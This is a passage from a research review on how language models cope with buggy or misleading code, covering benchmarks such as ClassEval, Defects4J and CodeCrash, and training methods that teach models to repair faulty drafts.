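To get many bugs of this kind, Zhang and colleagues had models write code without seeing the program it was for. They took 410 methods from ClassEval, a collection of Python classes with descriptions and tests, and blanked out parts of each method according to ten rules. For instance, one rule removes every operator, and another removes a single condition. The rules cover four kinds of change that programmers often have to make when they reuse code: changes to a method's inputs and outputs, its internal logic, the names it refers to, and its use of outside libraries.

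ClassEval has been public since 2023, so the researchers renamed everything in the code to stop the models from recalling the published solutions. The four models then filled the blanks using only the description of each method. The researchers restored the names, put each method back into its class and ran the tests. They kept a method if it failed a test and differed from the correct solution in one of the blanked places.

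This produced 3,683 pieces of code. Many contain more than one bug, and the individual bugs in the paper's table add up to 6,665, although Zhang and colleagues describe the set as 3,683 bugs. They checked 348 pieces by hand and found that about 91% met all their criteria. Most of the others contained an isolated bug, one that can be seen without the surrounding class.

The plausible wrong code was compared with two other versions. One has a blank in place of the bug, and the other has an isolated bug that a model inserted in the same place. For example, one method has to draw exactly four numbers for a game. The plausible wrong code draws five numbers and then checks that there are five. The code with the isolated bug draws three and checks that there are five, so it contradicts itself. In this case, the models corrected the isolated bug and filled in the blank correctly, but they left the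 plausible bug unchanged.

### What the wrong code costs

Averaged over all the bugs, Kimi-K2 did best with a pass@1 of 55.93%, and the other three models scored between 54.09% and 55.53%. A model that returned the supplied code unchanged would score zero, because every piece had failed a test. The models therefore wrote correct code despite the wrong code they were given in more than half of the cases, whereas CodeGen-2B scored 3.1% in the operator-change test. The tasks and formats differ too much for this comparison to measure progress, but it shows that newer models don't always repeat the faults in the code they are given.

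For each comparison, the researchers used the bugs that the model itself had generated. The comparison with isolated bugs covers only the cases for which they had a valid isolated bug. The pass@1 scores, in %, were:

| Model | Plausible bug | Blank | Plausible bug, matched cases | Isolated bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.2 | 68.7 | 49.4 | 55.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.2 | 71.1 | 46.7 | 50.7 |
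| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | 54.7 | 71.9 | 48.0 | 53.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 55.8 | 70.8 | 52.1 | 56.7 |

On average, the plausible bugs lowered the score by 23.16% (15 to 18 percentage points) relative to the blanks and by 9.56% (4 to 6 percentage points) relative to the isolated bugs.

The larger loss overstates the harm from plausibility. A blank marks exactly where something is missing, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, but the model has to find a wrong operator itself. An isolated bug is also unmarked, so the second comparison is fairer. It suggests that much of the loss comes from any unmarked wrong code in the method, and that plausibility adds a smaller amount.

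The effect of plausibility is larger for bugs in a method's internal logic, such as wrong operators, conditions and constants. In this category, GPT-4o scored 33.8 with the plausible bugs and 53.0 with the blanks. On the matched cases, it scored 37.5 with the plausible bugs and 47.8 with the isolated ones. For inputs and outputs, isolated bugs were about as hard as plausible ones, partly because the models that planted them often only added an unused parameter, which is easy to overlook.

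The gap is also wider for individual bugs than for whole programs. GPT-4o restored the correct code for 62.6% of the isolated bugs and 45.0% of the plausible ones. This measure requires the new code to match the reference solution exactly, so it misses correct repairs that use different code.

### Copied bugs and high confidence

Zhang and colleagues read 1,250 failed outputs. In nearly 60% of them, the model had copied the bug. In up to 30%, depending on the model, it had changed the code but not correctly. In up to 9.65%, it had removed the original bug and introduced another.

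Some of the copied bugs conflicted with other code that was clearly visible in the same class. In a snake game, Kimi-K2 kept code that only added a new position to the snake, although the class already had an `eat_food()` method that also updated the snake's length and the score. In another class, GPT-4o kept code that saved cookies line by line, although the method that loaded them read JSON.

The nearly 60% figure probably overstates the share of failures caused by copying. The sample included only outputs that failed the tests and also differed from the reference solution at the site of the bug. It excluded programs where the model corrected every bug exactly and then broke something else.

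When the models copied a bug, they gave its tokens an average probability of 0.983. The researchers read this as confidence that the code was right, but copying text from a prompt usually produces high probabilities anyway. The models also always chose the most probable token, so the average includes only tokens that ranked first. The surprise score from 2023 avoids this problem because it measures how probable an operator was before the model had seen it.

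The models' explanations are better evidence that they missed the bugs. The researchers asked for an explanation along with the adapted code and read 50 of the results. In 98% of them, the model failed to identify the bug. For example, Qwen3-Coder-Plus kept a condition that checked whether a standard deviation was zero but not whether it was missing. Its explanation said, "No adaptations have been made because the provided code is correct". In the one case where the model identified the bug, it also corrected it, perhaps because writing the explanation led it to reason about the code.

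These 50 cases came from bugs that the models had missed in the main test, so the 98% doesn't apply to plausible bugs in general. The models were also asked to adapt the code and explain the result, not to judge whether the code was correct. Models detect far more bugs when asked whether code is correct, although the studies that show this used different bugs.

### Bugs that the same model wrote

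Each of the four models did worst on the bugs it had generated itself. If each model had an equal chance of doing worst on any of the four sets, the probability of this would be (1/4)⁴, or 0.0039. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model's own choices are more plausible to it and so mislead it more easily.

The published ranking depends on an adjustment for how hard each set of bugs is. In the raw scores, only GPT-4o did worst on its own bugs, and the other three models did worst on GPT-4o's. After subtracting the average score for each set, which reproduces the published ranking, all four models do worst on their own bugs, but the differences are small. DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-Coder-Plus and Kimi-K2 score about 1 point lower on their own bugs than on their next-worst set, and GPT-4o scores about 0.01 points lower. This is a weak reason to have a different model check a draft, and the choice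 of model would barely affect the outcome here.

### Lines where programmers made mistakes

A model can also write a plausible bug when nothing in the prompt is wrong. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* tested this with 546 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java projects. Programmers had fixed each of these bugs by changing existing lines, and the researchers compared the first line of each model's continuation with the buggy and fixed versions. As a baseline, they also had the models write ordinary lines with a similar structure, mostly from the same files.

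The table gives the share of lines that matched exactly, in %. The last column is the share of each model's bugs that were identical to the historical bug:

| Model | Matched the fix | Matched the bug | Matched an ordinary line | Identical bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.7 | 27.8 | 33.5 | 82.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 22.9 | 16.7 | 45.4 | 51.1 |
| GPT-4 | 12.3 | 10.8 | 29.9 | 38.3 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 10.4 | 7.7 | 26.0 | 28.6 |
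| StarCoder2-15B | 5.7 | 4.9 | 15.6 | 23.5 |
| CodeGen-350M | 5.5 | 4.8 | 16.7 | 17.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 6.2 | 3.3 | 18.5 | 15.0 |

GPT-4's scores of 12.27% and 29.85% are therefore match rates, not pass rates. The models wrote only one line, so the researchers could not run the programs, and a correct line with different wording would not count as a match. Even on ordinary lines, GPT-4's answer failed to match about 70% of the time. The gap between the two scores is better evidence than either score alone, though the lines where programmers made mistakes may simply be harder to predict.

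The paper's best-known figure is that 44.44% of the bugs the models wrote were identical to the historical ones. The seven percentages in the last column average 36.7%, and adding up all the models' bugs gives 415 identical ones out of 1,043, or 39.8%. Neither matches the published figure, and the paper doesn't explain how 44.44% was calculated.

The remaining "bugs" are also uncertain. If a line matched neither version exactly but was similar enough to at least one, the researchers counted it as a bug when its text was closer to the buggy version, even though such a line can still work.

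GPT-4o's figure of 82.6% probably reflects memorization of this collection. It reproduced either the bug or the fix on 55.5% of the bug-prone lines but matched only 33.5% of ordinary lines, which is hard to explain unless it had seen both versions in training. On a second set of bugs, from October 2021 to September 2023, it wrote 117 identical bugs out of 567 (20.6%).

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, matched the fix in 13.9% of the bug-prone lines and the bug in 11.9%. It matched 29.9% of the ordinary lines. These rates are almost the same as GPT-4's. Reasoning may not help much here because the code above a line often doesn't determine what the line should be. It may help more with a reversed operator, because the description contradicts it.

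### Comments that contradict the code

In the operator-change test, the description is right and the code is wrong. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested the reverse by adding false comments to correct programs and asking models what the programs would output. In the summing function, such a comment might say that the loop subtracts each number, although the code adds it.

The tests covered 1,279 programs and 17 models without built-in reasoning, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the models had to answer at once, generic false comments lowered their accuracy by 13.5 percentage points on average. False messages in print statements, which display text while the program runs, lowered it by 13.3 points, and plausible but wrong hints about the result lowered it by 11.1 points.

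Asking the models to work through the program step by step reduced the damage. The relative loss fell from 24.1% to 14.9% for the false comments and from 19.7% to 6.2% for the hints. For the print statements it fell only from 23.6% to 19.6%, because the models often included the messages in their reasoning. The final abstract of *CodeCrash* reports an average loss of 23.2% without step-by-step reasoning and 13.8% with it.

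An instruction to ignore the comments was useful only when the models also wrote out their steps. On the 479 programs that came from real solutions to coding problems, DeepSeek-V3 scored as follows, in %:

| Prompt | No comments | False comments | False comments, told to ignore them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 67.8 | 39.7 | 41.8 |
| Step by step | 92.1 | 70.2 | 82.1 |

Lam and colleagues also tested three reasoning models on these programs. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

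| Model | False comments | False print messages | Wrong hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | −12.3 | −3.6 | −19.6 |
| o3-mini, high effort | −5.6 | −0.6 | −28.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −2.7 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| QwQ-32B | −4.6 | −1.9 | −1.0 |

Without the added text, each of these models scored at least 98.9%. Reasoning protected DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ almost completely from the wrong hints, but not o3-mini, which did worse with more reasoning effort. The hints also made the models' reasoning much longer. On four programs, QwQ produced more than 32,000 tokens. In the one case examined closely, its reasoning reached the right output, then expressed doubt about it because of the hint, and ended by repeating "Hmm" thousands of times.

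When code and words conflicted, many of the models in *CodeCrash* wrongly followed the words, while CodeGen wrongly followed the code, so models don't consistently favor code over words. A model that always followed the code would do well in the first test and fail the second. Both tests require the model to work out which part of the prompt determines the correct answer and check the other part against it.

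### Descriptions written from faulty code

A description can expose a bug only if it was written without relying on the buggy code. Many projects have documentation that a person or model wrote from the existing code. If a model writes a docstring for the summing function with `-=`, it may describe the function as returning the negative of the sum, and the description will then match the buggy code.

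*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) examines this problem when models write tests. Two models, Gemini and Qwen, each wrote docstrings for 318 buggy methods, using a procedure meant to keep the bugs out. Forty-eight of Gemini's docstrings still described the buggy behavior as intended. The bug misled test generation for 24 of those 48 methods (50%), compared with 19 of the other 270 (7%). For Qwen, the shares were 35% and 7%. The bugs themselves may explain part of the difference, since a bug subtle enough to get into the docstring may also be harder to test for.

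*On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) reports that accurate comments can help models fix bugs. With comments generated from the buggy code, every model did as well as before or slightly worse.

### Irrelevant text changes individual answers

Some of the mistakes a model makes after reading misleading text might also occur after any other extra text. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) measured how much irrelevant text alone can change a model's answers. They placed about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before questions from four general question-answering benchmarks, none of them about code. They sampled 20 answers to each question without the extra text and 20 with it, spread over ten different texts. Most of the models answered without reasoning.

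For question i, let Δᵢ be the accuracy with the irrelevant text minus the accuracy without it. The usual measure is the average of Δᵢ, in which gains and losses cancel. The researchers also computed the instability, which ignores the direction of each change:

instability = average of |Δᵢ|

Suppose a model's accuracy rises from 50% to 80% on one question and falls from 80% to 50% on another. The average change is 0, but the instability is 30 percentage points. Random variation between samples would produce some instability even without an effect, so the researchers estimated that amount and subtracted it.

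On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, the results in percentage points were:

| Model | Average change | Instability | Average loss on the worst-hit tenth of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

Across all four benchmarks, the average changed by at most 0.9 points for GPT-5.5 and 2.1 for GPT-5.4. It changed more for some other models, such as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which improved by 8.5 points on one benchmark. Letting a model reason for longer reduced the instability but did not remove it.

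Irrelevant text contains no information about the answer, so it helps on some questions and hurts on others. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang found almost no correlation between the questions it affected in different models. Misleading text points to a particular wrong answer, so it should lower the average score, and it can lead several models to make the same mistake, as the plus sign did.

If a model solves a task and then fails it after someone adds a faulty line, the line's meaning may not be the cause, because any added text can change an answer. Repeated samples and a harmless edit of the same length would show how much of the effect comes from the fault. The plus sign is unlikely to be such an accident, since all four models kept it. Random changes would mostly cancel out, so they don't easily explain the large average losses in the adaptation study either.

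### Coding agents and defects nobody mentions

Coding agents can search a whole project and run its code, so they could in principle find the kind of evidence GPT-4o failed to use for the plus sign. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice problems that the task doesn't mention. They collected 212 cases from 35 open-source projects in which a programmer's change passed review but contained a defect that a later change fixed, after a median of 88 days. In one case, a programmer changed how the testing tool Pytest recognises a separate Python installation. The new method relied on a file that one popular package manager doesn't create, so Pytest began to collect tests from installed packages.

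The 11 agents received the original task and the project as it was before the change. On average, they completed the task in 60.7% of cases, but completed it and avoided the later defect in only 14.8%. Claude Opus 5 did both most often, at 24.5%. The agents succeeded in 91.2% of cases when the researchers told them about the defect.

The agents could thus fix most of these defects but usually didn't anticipate them. Similarly, the models in the adaptation study could often write the right code but missed the bug in the code they received. The agents, however, received no misleading code. The benchmark also selects defects that the original programmer and the reviewers had missed, so the 14.8% figure is weak evidence about how often agents introduce defects in ordinary work.

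A prompt that encouraged the agents to look ahead raised Claude Opus 5's combined rate by 11.3 points. But with such prompts, many of the models completed a smaller share of the original tasks. Popular add-on instructions for code review did not raise the combined rate.

The state of the code also affects how well a model can repair it later. In the experiment with wrong diagnoses described earlier, Jaiswal and colleagues let five models from 2025 and 2026 revise faulty programs up to five times, showing them a failing test each time. Most of the programs the models repaired were working after two rounds. In another part of the experiment, the models first followed a series of wrong diagnoses, then tried to repair the resulting code without them. Most of those programs never passed more tests than the original faulty version. The researchers attribute this to the damaged code, but they had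 selected programs on which the models had already gone wrong, so the problems may also have been harder.

### Comparing types of model

No published study appears to have repeated buggy-HumanEval with the reasoning models or coding agents of 2025 and 2026. *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning* (2025) uses a similar method, which includes changing operators, for instance from `+` to `-`. But it tests whether models can reason about what the changed programs do, so the models have no fault to correct.

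The nearest substitutes allow a rough comparison by type of model. The scores in % were:

| Test | Model | How it answers | With the difficulty | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting plausible wrong code | GPT-4o | At once | 53.2 | 68.7 |
| Output of a program with false comments | GPT-4o | At once | 45.7 | 64.5 |
| Output of a program with false comments | GPT-4o | Step by step | 87.5 | 94.4 |
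| Output of a program with false comments | DeepSeek-R1 | Built-in reasoning | 97.1 | 99.8 |
| Next line where a bug once stood | GPT-4 | At once | 12.3 | 29.9 |
| Next line where a bug once stood | DeepSeek-R1 | Built-in reasoning | 13.9 | 29.9 |

Only the rows for the same test are comparable. They suggest that reasoning helps a great deal when a model can settle the conflict by tracing the code in the prompt, and hardly at all when the prompt doesn't contain the answer. A model can catch a reversed operator by tracing, because it can run an example from the docstring through the code and see that the result is wrong. We therefore expect a reasoning model to correct most of the operators in buggy-HumanEval if it can return the whole function, but nobody has measured this. The plus sign is harder, because the evidence is in the rest of the class and the model has little reason to look there.

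Newer models have replaced GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so these scores describe the models of 2024 and early 2025. The more recent results come from agents. GPT-5.6 Sol produced working, secure solutions less than half as often when code elsewhere in the project was insecure. However, that agent was imitating similar code nearby rather than completing a faulty draft.

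## Whether training can teach models to rewrite faulty code

In 2024, Wang and colleagues trained versions of CodeGen, InCoder and StarCoder specifically to repair a faulty draft, unlike any of the models tested in the previous section. After training, the models solved many more problems from a faulty prefix. They also did better with the faulty code than models without this training did with no code, though only by 1.5 to 3.5 points for the larger models.

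### Writing the whole program from a draft

In plain continuation, the output begins where the prefix ends. Wang and colleagues instead had the model read the specification h and the prefix s and then write the complete program from its first line. Each training example also contained a correct solution t̂, and training maximised its probability:

Pr(t̂ | h, s) = ∏ᵢ p(t̂ᵢ | h, s, t̂₁ … t̂ᵢ₋₁)

The training still uses ordinary next-token prediction, and only the examples are new. For the summing function, the draft would contain `total -= x` and the solution `total += x`, so a model that copied the minus sign would have a high loss at that token. Nearly everywhere else, the solution repeats the draft, so copying lowers the loss. The model therefore learns to treat the draft as a mostly correct hint.

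After this training, CodeGen-2B changed the `-=` in `below_zero` to `+=` and kept the rest of the draft. The untrained model also wrote a correct program from the written description alone, but it named the function `neg_balance`, so any code that called `below_zero` would have failed.

### Seven ways to make a draft faulty

Wang and colleagues looked at contest submissions from 1,000 people to find common mistakes, and wrote software to imitate seven of them:

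| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong variable name | `numbers` becomes `number` |
| Missing keyword | a `break`, `continue` or `return` disappears |
| Wrong number | `m < 59` becomes `m < 60` |
| `while` replaced by `if` | `while True:` becomes `if True:` |
| Missing condition | `a % i == 0 and b % i == 0` becomes `a % i == 0` |
| Missing branch | an `elif` or `else` branch disappears |
| Wrong operator | `elem - elem2` becomes `elem + elem2` |

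The software parsed a correct solution, made one change and cut the program off at a random line after that change. The researchers don't mention running the altered programs, so some of the changes may have been harmless.

The solutions came from 3,000 problems in CodeContests, a collection of programming-contest tasks, and 875 problems in MBPP. They provided 100,000 training examples, of which 53,636 had a faulty prefix. The other 46,364 had a correct prefix, made by keeping the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of a solution's lines.

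Wang and colleagues included the correct prefixes because the untrained repair methods had often damaged correct code. A model trained only on faulty prefixes could learn to change every prefix. Even so, more than half of the training prefixes contained a fault. That share is probably higher than in most users' code, and it may have made the models edit too often.

### Refining the program over three rounds

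A model may miss the fault the first time, so Wang and colleagues also let it revise its own output:

```python
draft = prefix
for _ in range(3):
    program = model(specification, draft)
    draft = first_lines(program, count_lines(prefix))
```

The final answer is the last `program`. In each round, the software keeps only as many lines of the new program as the original prefix had, and the model rewrites the whole program from those lines. With the five-line prefix of `below_zero`, a model that corrects the operator in round one starts round two from a correct draft, and one that misses it gets two more chances. The loop runs no tests and always takes three rounds, so a later round can break a program that was already correct.

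In a second phase, the researchers trained the models to rewrite faulty code. They ran the loop on the training examples with the model from the first phase, cut its outputs to the length of the prefix, and paired them with the correct solutions. This produced 207,272 new examples for further training. The faults in these examples are ones the model overlooked or introduced itself, so they are less artificial than the seven planted changes.

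### Scores with one and two faults

The pass@1 scores on buggy-HumanEval, in %, were:

| Model | Faulty prefix, untrained | No prefix, untrained | Best untrained repair | Trained, one pass | Trained, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2B | 3.1 | 9.3 | 24.9 | 19.2 | 20.4 |
| InCoder-6B | 1.0 | 6.9 | 25.2 | 25.5 | 26.8 |
| CodeGen-16B | 17.5 | 30.4 | 27.1 | 31.3 | 33.2 |
| StarCoder | 18.2 | 35.4 | 26.4 | 36.1 | 37.8 |

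The fourth column gives the better result from the two code-rewriting methods, one applied before completion and the other after. The CodeGen-16B scores come from the higher of the two published sets mentioned earlier.

CodeGen-2B does not consistently beat the other methods after training, although Wang and colleagues write that their models "consistently outperform" them. It scores 20.4, compared with 24.9 for the untrained model when other software first rewrites the most suspicious line. For the two larger models, training easily beats both rewriting methods, but so does deleting the user's code.

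Wang and colleagues kept the 100 MBPP problems of their own tests, mentioned earlier, out of training. Each faulty prefix contains one of the seven changes in b-MBPP and two in b2-MBPP. With three rounds of refinement, the pass@1 scores in % were:

| Model | No prefix, untrained | One fault, untrained | One fault, trained | Two faults, untrained | Two faults, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2B | 6.7 | 4.9 | 19.3 | 4.4 | 14.2 |
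| InCoder-6B | 9.1 | 2.4 | 23.3 | 1.5 | 21.3 |
| CodeGen-16B | 35.6 | 13.1 | 39.1 | 12.6 | 37.1 |
| StarCoder | 40.5 | 14.2 | 43.9 | 13.8 | 42.6 |

A second fault lowers the trained models' scores by 1.3 to 5.1 points. The method that repairs the finished program drops much more, from 19.2 to 4.9 for InCoder-6B.

Across the four benchmarks, models given three rounds score between 1.2 and 3.8 points higher than models given one pass. The largest gain is for CodeGen-2B on code with two faults. However, the three-round models also had the second phase of training. Wang and colleagues don't report how those models score in a single pass, so the extra training may account for some of the gain.

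### What happens to correct drafts

The trained models do slightly worse than untrained ones when the prefix is correct. With three rounds, the pass@1 scores in % were:

| Model and benchmark | Correct prefix, untrained | Correct prefix, trained | Faulty prefix, untrained | Faulty prefix, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2B, HumanEval | 54.9 | 52.1 | 3.1 | 20.4 |
| CodeGen-2B, FixEval | 37.8 | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.6 |
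| CodeGen-16B, HumanEval | 63.4 | 59.7 | 17.5 | 33.2 |
| CodeGen-16B, FixEval | 50.2 | 45.9 | 16.4 | 31.2 |

By the same break-even calculation, CodeGen-2B's training gives a net benefit on HumanEval when more than 14% of prefixes are faulty (2.8 / (2.8 + 17.3)). For CodeGen-16B the threshold is 19%, compared with 63% for rewriting a suspicious line before completion. On FixEval, the thresholds for the trained models are 10% and 23%.

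Training has a small lead over deletion when the draft is faulty and a much larger one when it is correct. With the draft deleted, CodeGen-16B scores 30.4 on HumanEval in both cases. The trained model scores 33.2 with a faulty draft and 59.7 with a correct one. This makes training more useful in a code editor, where it isn't known in advance whether a draft is faulty. If half the drafts are faulty, the trained model averages about 46, plain completion about 40 and deletion about 30.

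To measure how much of the user's approach survived, Wang and colleagues compared CodeGen-16B's passing programs with the reference solutions using BLEU, a score based on how many short token sequences two texts share. On all four benchmarks, programs from the trained model were more similar to the reference than programs written without the draft. This is only indirect evidence that the model preserved the user's code, because the comparison uses the whole reference solution, not the lines the user wrote. The two methods may also have solved different problems. The researchers acknowledge that similar text doesn't guarantee similar intent, and that users generally don't expect a completion tool to overwrite their code.

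### Results by type of fault

For CodeGen-2B, Wang and colleagues compared the trained model with the two untrained rewriting methods on each of the seven changes. Repairing the finished program did exceptionally badly on missing keywords, missing conditions and missing branches. The repair model, RealiT, looks for a wrong token and replaces it, so it has no token to replace when the fault is missing code. The method that first rewrites a suspicious line has a similar problem, but a model that writes the whole program can add a missing branch as easily as it can change an operator.

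Some of these faults are easier to fix than they look. If the missing `break` belonged at the very end of the prefix, the draft is just unfinished, and the model can add the `break` as part of an ordinary completion.

### Whether the models learned only to undo known changes

The same software made the faults for training and for the MBPP tests, and the reversed operators of buggy-HumanEval are also one of the seven kinds of fault used in training. The trained models may therefore have learned to recognise seven kinds of edit rather than to check a draft against its description. The cleanest test would be to leave one kind of fault out of training and then test the model on it, but Wang and colleagues didn't do this.

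Buggy-FixEval is the best substitute, because Dinh and colleagues took its faults from people's rejected submissions. It isn't wholly unfamiliar, since the seven changes imitate mistakes in the same kind of submission. The pass@1 scores, in %, were:

| Model | Faulty prefix, untrained | No prefix, untrained | Trained, one pass | Trained, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2B | 4.3 | 8.6 | 8.1 | 9.6 |
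| InCoder-6B | 1.8 | 6.4 | 7.3 | 8.8 |
| CodeGen-16B | 16.4 | 28.2 | 29.1 | 31.2 |
| StarCoder | 17.1 | 29.9 | 30.1 | 31.8 |

On real mistakes, scores roughly double from the first column for the larger models and rise even more steeply for the smaller ones, so part of the gain carries over. If the models could only undo the seven changes, real mistakes should still mislead them and their scores should barely rise. But every trained model scores only 1 to 3 points above the score with no code. A model could achieve most of this by learning to distrust the draft and solve the problem from the description, without finding the mistake.

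Comparing how much the trained models gain from faulty and correct drafts helps to separate these explanations. On buggy-HumanEval, a correct draft raises the trained CodeGen-2B's score 42.8 points above its no-prefix score, and a faulty one raises it 11.1 points, or 26% as much. On buggy-FixEval, the same model gains only about 3% as much from a faulty draft as from a correct one. This fits the objection well, since the small model benefits far more from drafts with a familiar kind of fault than from drafts with real mistakes. For CodeGen-16B, however, the share is 10% on buggy-HumanEval and 17% on buggy-FixEval, the opposite of what we would expect if the objection were right.

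Training on thousands of solved problems could also have made the models better programmers in general. Ruling this out would require testing the trained models with no prefix, but Wang and colleagues report that score only for the untrained models. The slightly lower scores on correct prefixes suggest that any general improvement was small, but it could still account for a lead of 2 or 3 points.

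The trained models are also poor at undoing even the changes they were trained to undo. CodeGen-2B scores 20.4 on buggy-HumanEval, but would score about 52 if it always restored the original operator.

### Random and plausible wrong operators

Diffusion language models, which fill in blanks in any order instead of writing from left to right, allow a more direct test of the objection. Such a model can blank out a token already in the program and predict it again, so the output format doesn't prevent it from correcting an operator. But its usual training measures the loss only at the blanks, so it never learns to recognize when a visible token is wrong.

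In *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) replaced each visible token with a random one 10% of the time and trained the model to assign a high probability to the original token. To test the models, they took correct programs from HumanEval and MBPP and replaced an operator, a name or a number in each. The software blanked out every token to which the model assigned a probability of 0.9 or less, and the model filled the blanks.

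Before any further training, the 8-billion-parameter model LLaDA repaired 55.1% of the programs with one wrong token in a single round. Ordinary further training on code raised this to 60.0%, and training with wrong tokens raised it to 72.5%. Training with wrong tokens also improved the model's ability to locate the fault much more than the same amount of ordinary training did. On the HumanEval programs, the model gave the wrong token the lowest probability in 16.5% of cases before further training, 15.2% after ordinary training and 60.8% after training with wrong tokens. Over all the test programs, including those from MBPP, ordinary training raised the share from 17.3% to 39.3%, while training with wrong tokens raised it to 69.1%.

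The training and test faults were both random, however. Zhang, Peng and colleagues therefore built a second test in which the wrong token was one that the original model considered likely at that place, such as `>=` instead of `<` in `distance < threshold`. They ran it on a much smaller model with half a billion parameters. For operators, the results after up to four rounds, in %, were:

| Training | Random operator: ranked least probable | Random operator: program repaired | Plausible operator: ranked least probable | Plausible operator: program repaired |
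|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 14.0 | 28.0 | 8.3 | 19.4 |
| Ordinary further training | 13.7 | 26.4 | 7.6 | 16.8 |
| Training with wrong tokens | 22.1 | 30.7 | 10.1 | 18.7 |

When the wrong operator was plausible, the specially trained model kept only 30% of its lead over the ordinarily trained model in locating the fault, and it repaired slightly fewer programs than the original model. Much of its apparent skill with operators therefore came from spotting tokens that looked out of place. With plausible wrong names, it still repaired more programs than the original model (30.1% against 26.7%). Nobody has run the plausible version of the experiment on the 8-billion-parameter model, which was much better at locating random faults.

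Zhang, Peng and colleagues also tested the small models on 940 incorrect programs that the original model had written. No model repaired more than one. These programs typically differed from the reference solution by 59 tokens, and this kind of editing can't insert or delete tokens, so the test was too hard to show whether the models noticed the errors.

The experiment also raises a doubt about including correct code in training. When the researchers added a small loss on the correct visible tokens, more rounds of revision made the results worse instead of slightly better. The model had become more confident in all visible tokens, including the wrong ones. The effect was modest, and each version was trained only once. Wang and colleagues used correct prefixes differently, as whole examples in which the right answer was to leave the draft unchanged.

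### Rewarding recovery from a wrong start

More recent work uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. This method suits faulty drafts because the model can recover in any way that leads to a right answer, so training doesn't need a reference repair.

In *DenoiseRL*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had a weak model write wrong solutions to maths problems. They placed the beginning of a wrong solution at the start of a stronger model's answer and rewarded the stronger model only if it reached the right result. The software showed the stronger model more of the wrong solution if it succeeded more than 75% of the time on a problem, and less if it succeeded less often.

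In one example, a school has between 150 and 200 students, and the wrong solution gives only two of the nine possible numbers. The trained model continued with "Let's re-evaluate the problem step by step" and found all nine. A model can correct itself this way in a maths answer, though not in plain continuation of code, because only the final result of a maths answer counts.

Across five reasoning benchmarks, the method raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter model to 44.9%, compared with 43.0% for the same reinforcement learning without wrong beginnings. When Xu and colleagues used correct beginnings from the weak model instead, it scored only 39.6%, so the benefit came from having to recover. The method also raised success on household tasks in a text-based simulator, from 79.9% to 88.1% in unfamiliar rooms. But the maths benchmarks contained no wrong beginnings, so they show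 that the models became better at solving problems but don't measure how well they resist someone else's mistake.

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) measured recovery directly in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*. They started with maths problems that a small reasoning model already solved almost every time. These problems teach it little because reinforcement learning depends on the spread between good and bad answers. With a success rate of p, that spread is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.22 at 95% and 0.5 at 50%. The researchers collected the model's rare wrong answers and had it continue each one from a point where it succeeded about half the time.

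They then gave each model the first 30% of one of its own right or wrong answers to 131 test questions. The accuracy, in %, was:

| Model | No prefix | Wrong prefix | Correct prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.3 | 38.3 | 70.3 |
| Trained on wrong prefixes | 53.4 | 46.9 | 65.5 |

The wrong prefix lowered the trained model's accuracy by 6.5 points, compared with 12.0 before training. A model trained on harder problems without wrong prefixes lost 16.9 points, although it was about as accurate overall, so the resistance wasn't a by-product of general ability. However, the trained model also makes less use of correct prefixes. It scores 8.6 points higher than the original model on wrong prefixes and 4.8 points lower on correct ones, so on this test it is more accurate than the original only if more than about 36% of prefixes are wrong.

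Wang's models show the same trade-off with code, and here too it is uncertain how far the skill extends. The test questions were new, but the wrong prefixes were each model's own mistakes, the same kind it had trained on. The experiment covered only maths and one model with 1.5 billion parameters. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) reports that similar training on flawed reasoning makes models safer, including under repeated attempts to override their reasoning.

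### From planted bugs to real ones

Training on faulty code gives mixed results on unfamiliar bugs. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) describes training one model to alternately create bugs and fix them, with unit tests used to check the fixes. Under the standard form of this training, the model got better at fixing bugs written by language models but worse at fixing bugs written by people. As training went on, the bugs it created could become difficult in unrealistic ways, and it learned to repair those.

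Training on a wider range of faults seems to help. *BuggyMLE* (2026) trained models with reinforcement learning on bugs planted in machine-learning code, then tested them on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems from open-source projects. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on bugs of all difficulties solved significantly more problems than it had before training. Models trained only on easy bugs or only on hard ones did worse than the original model.

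The origin of the bugs also matters. *BugPilot* (2025) reports that models learn more efficiently from bugs that coding agents introduce by accident during ordinary development work than from bugs the agents plant on purpose. *RXSynth* (2026) cites earlier work in which artificial bugs selected for their similarity to real ones were more useful than a larger unfiltered set, and in which training on a full artificial set could make a model worse. Still, artificial bugs can work well. An agent trained on the model-written bugs of *SWE-Synth* (2025) solved 15.33% of SWE-bench Lite, compared with 13% for one trained on SWE-Gym, an earlier training set.

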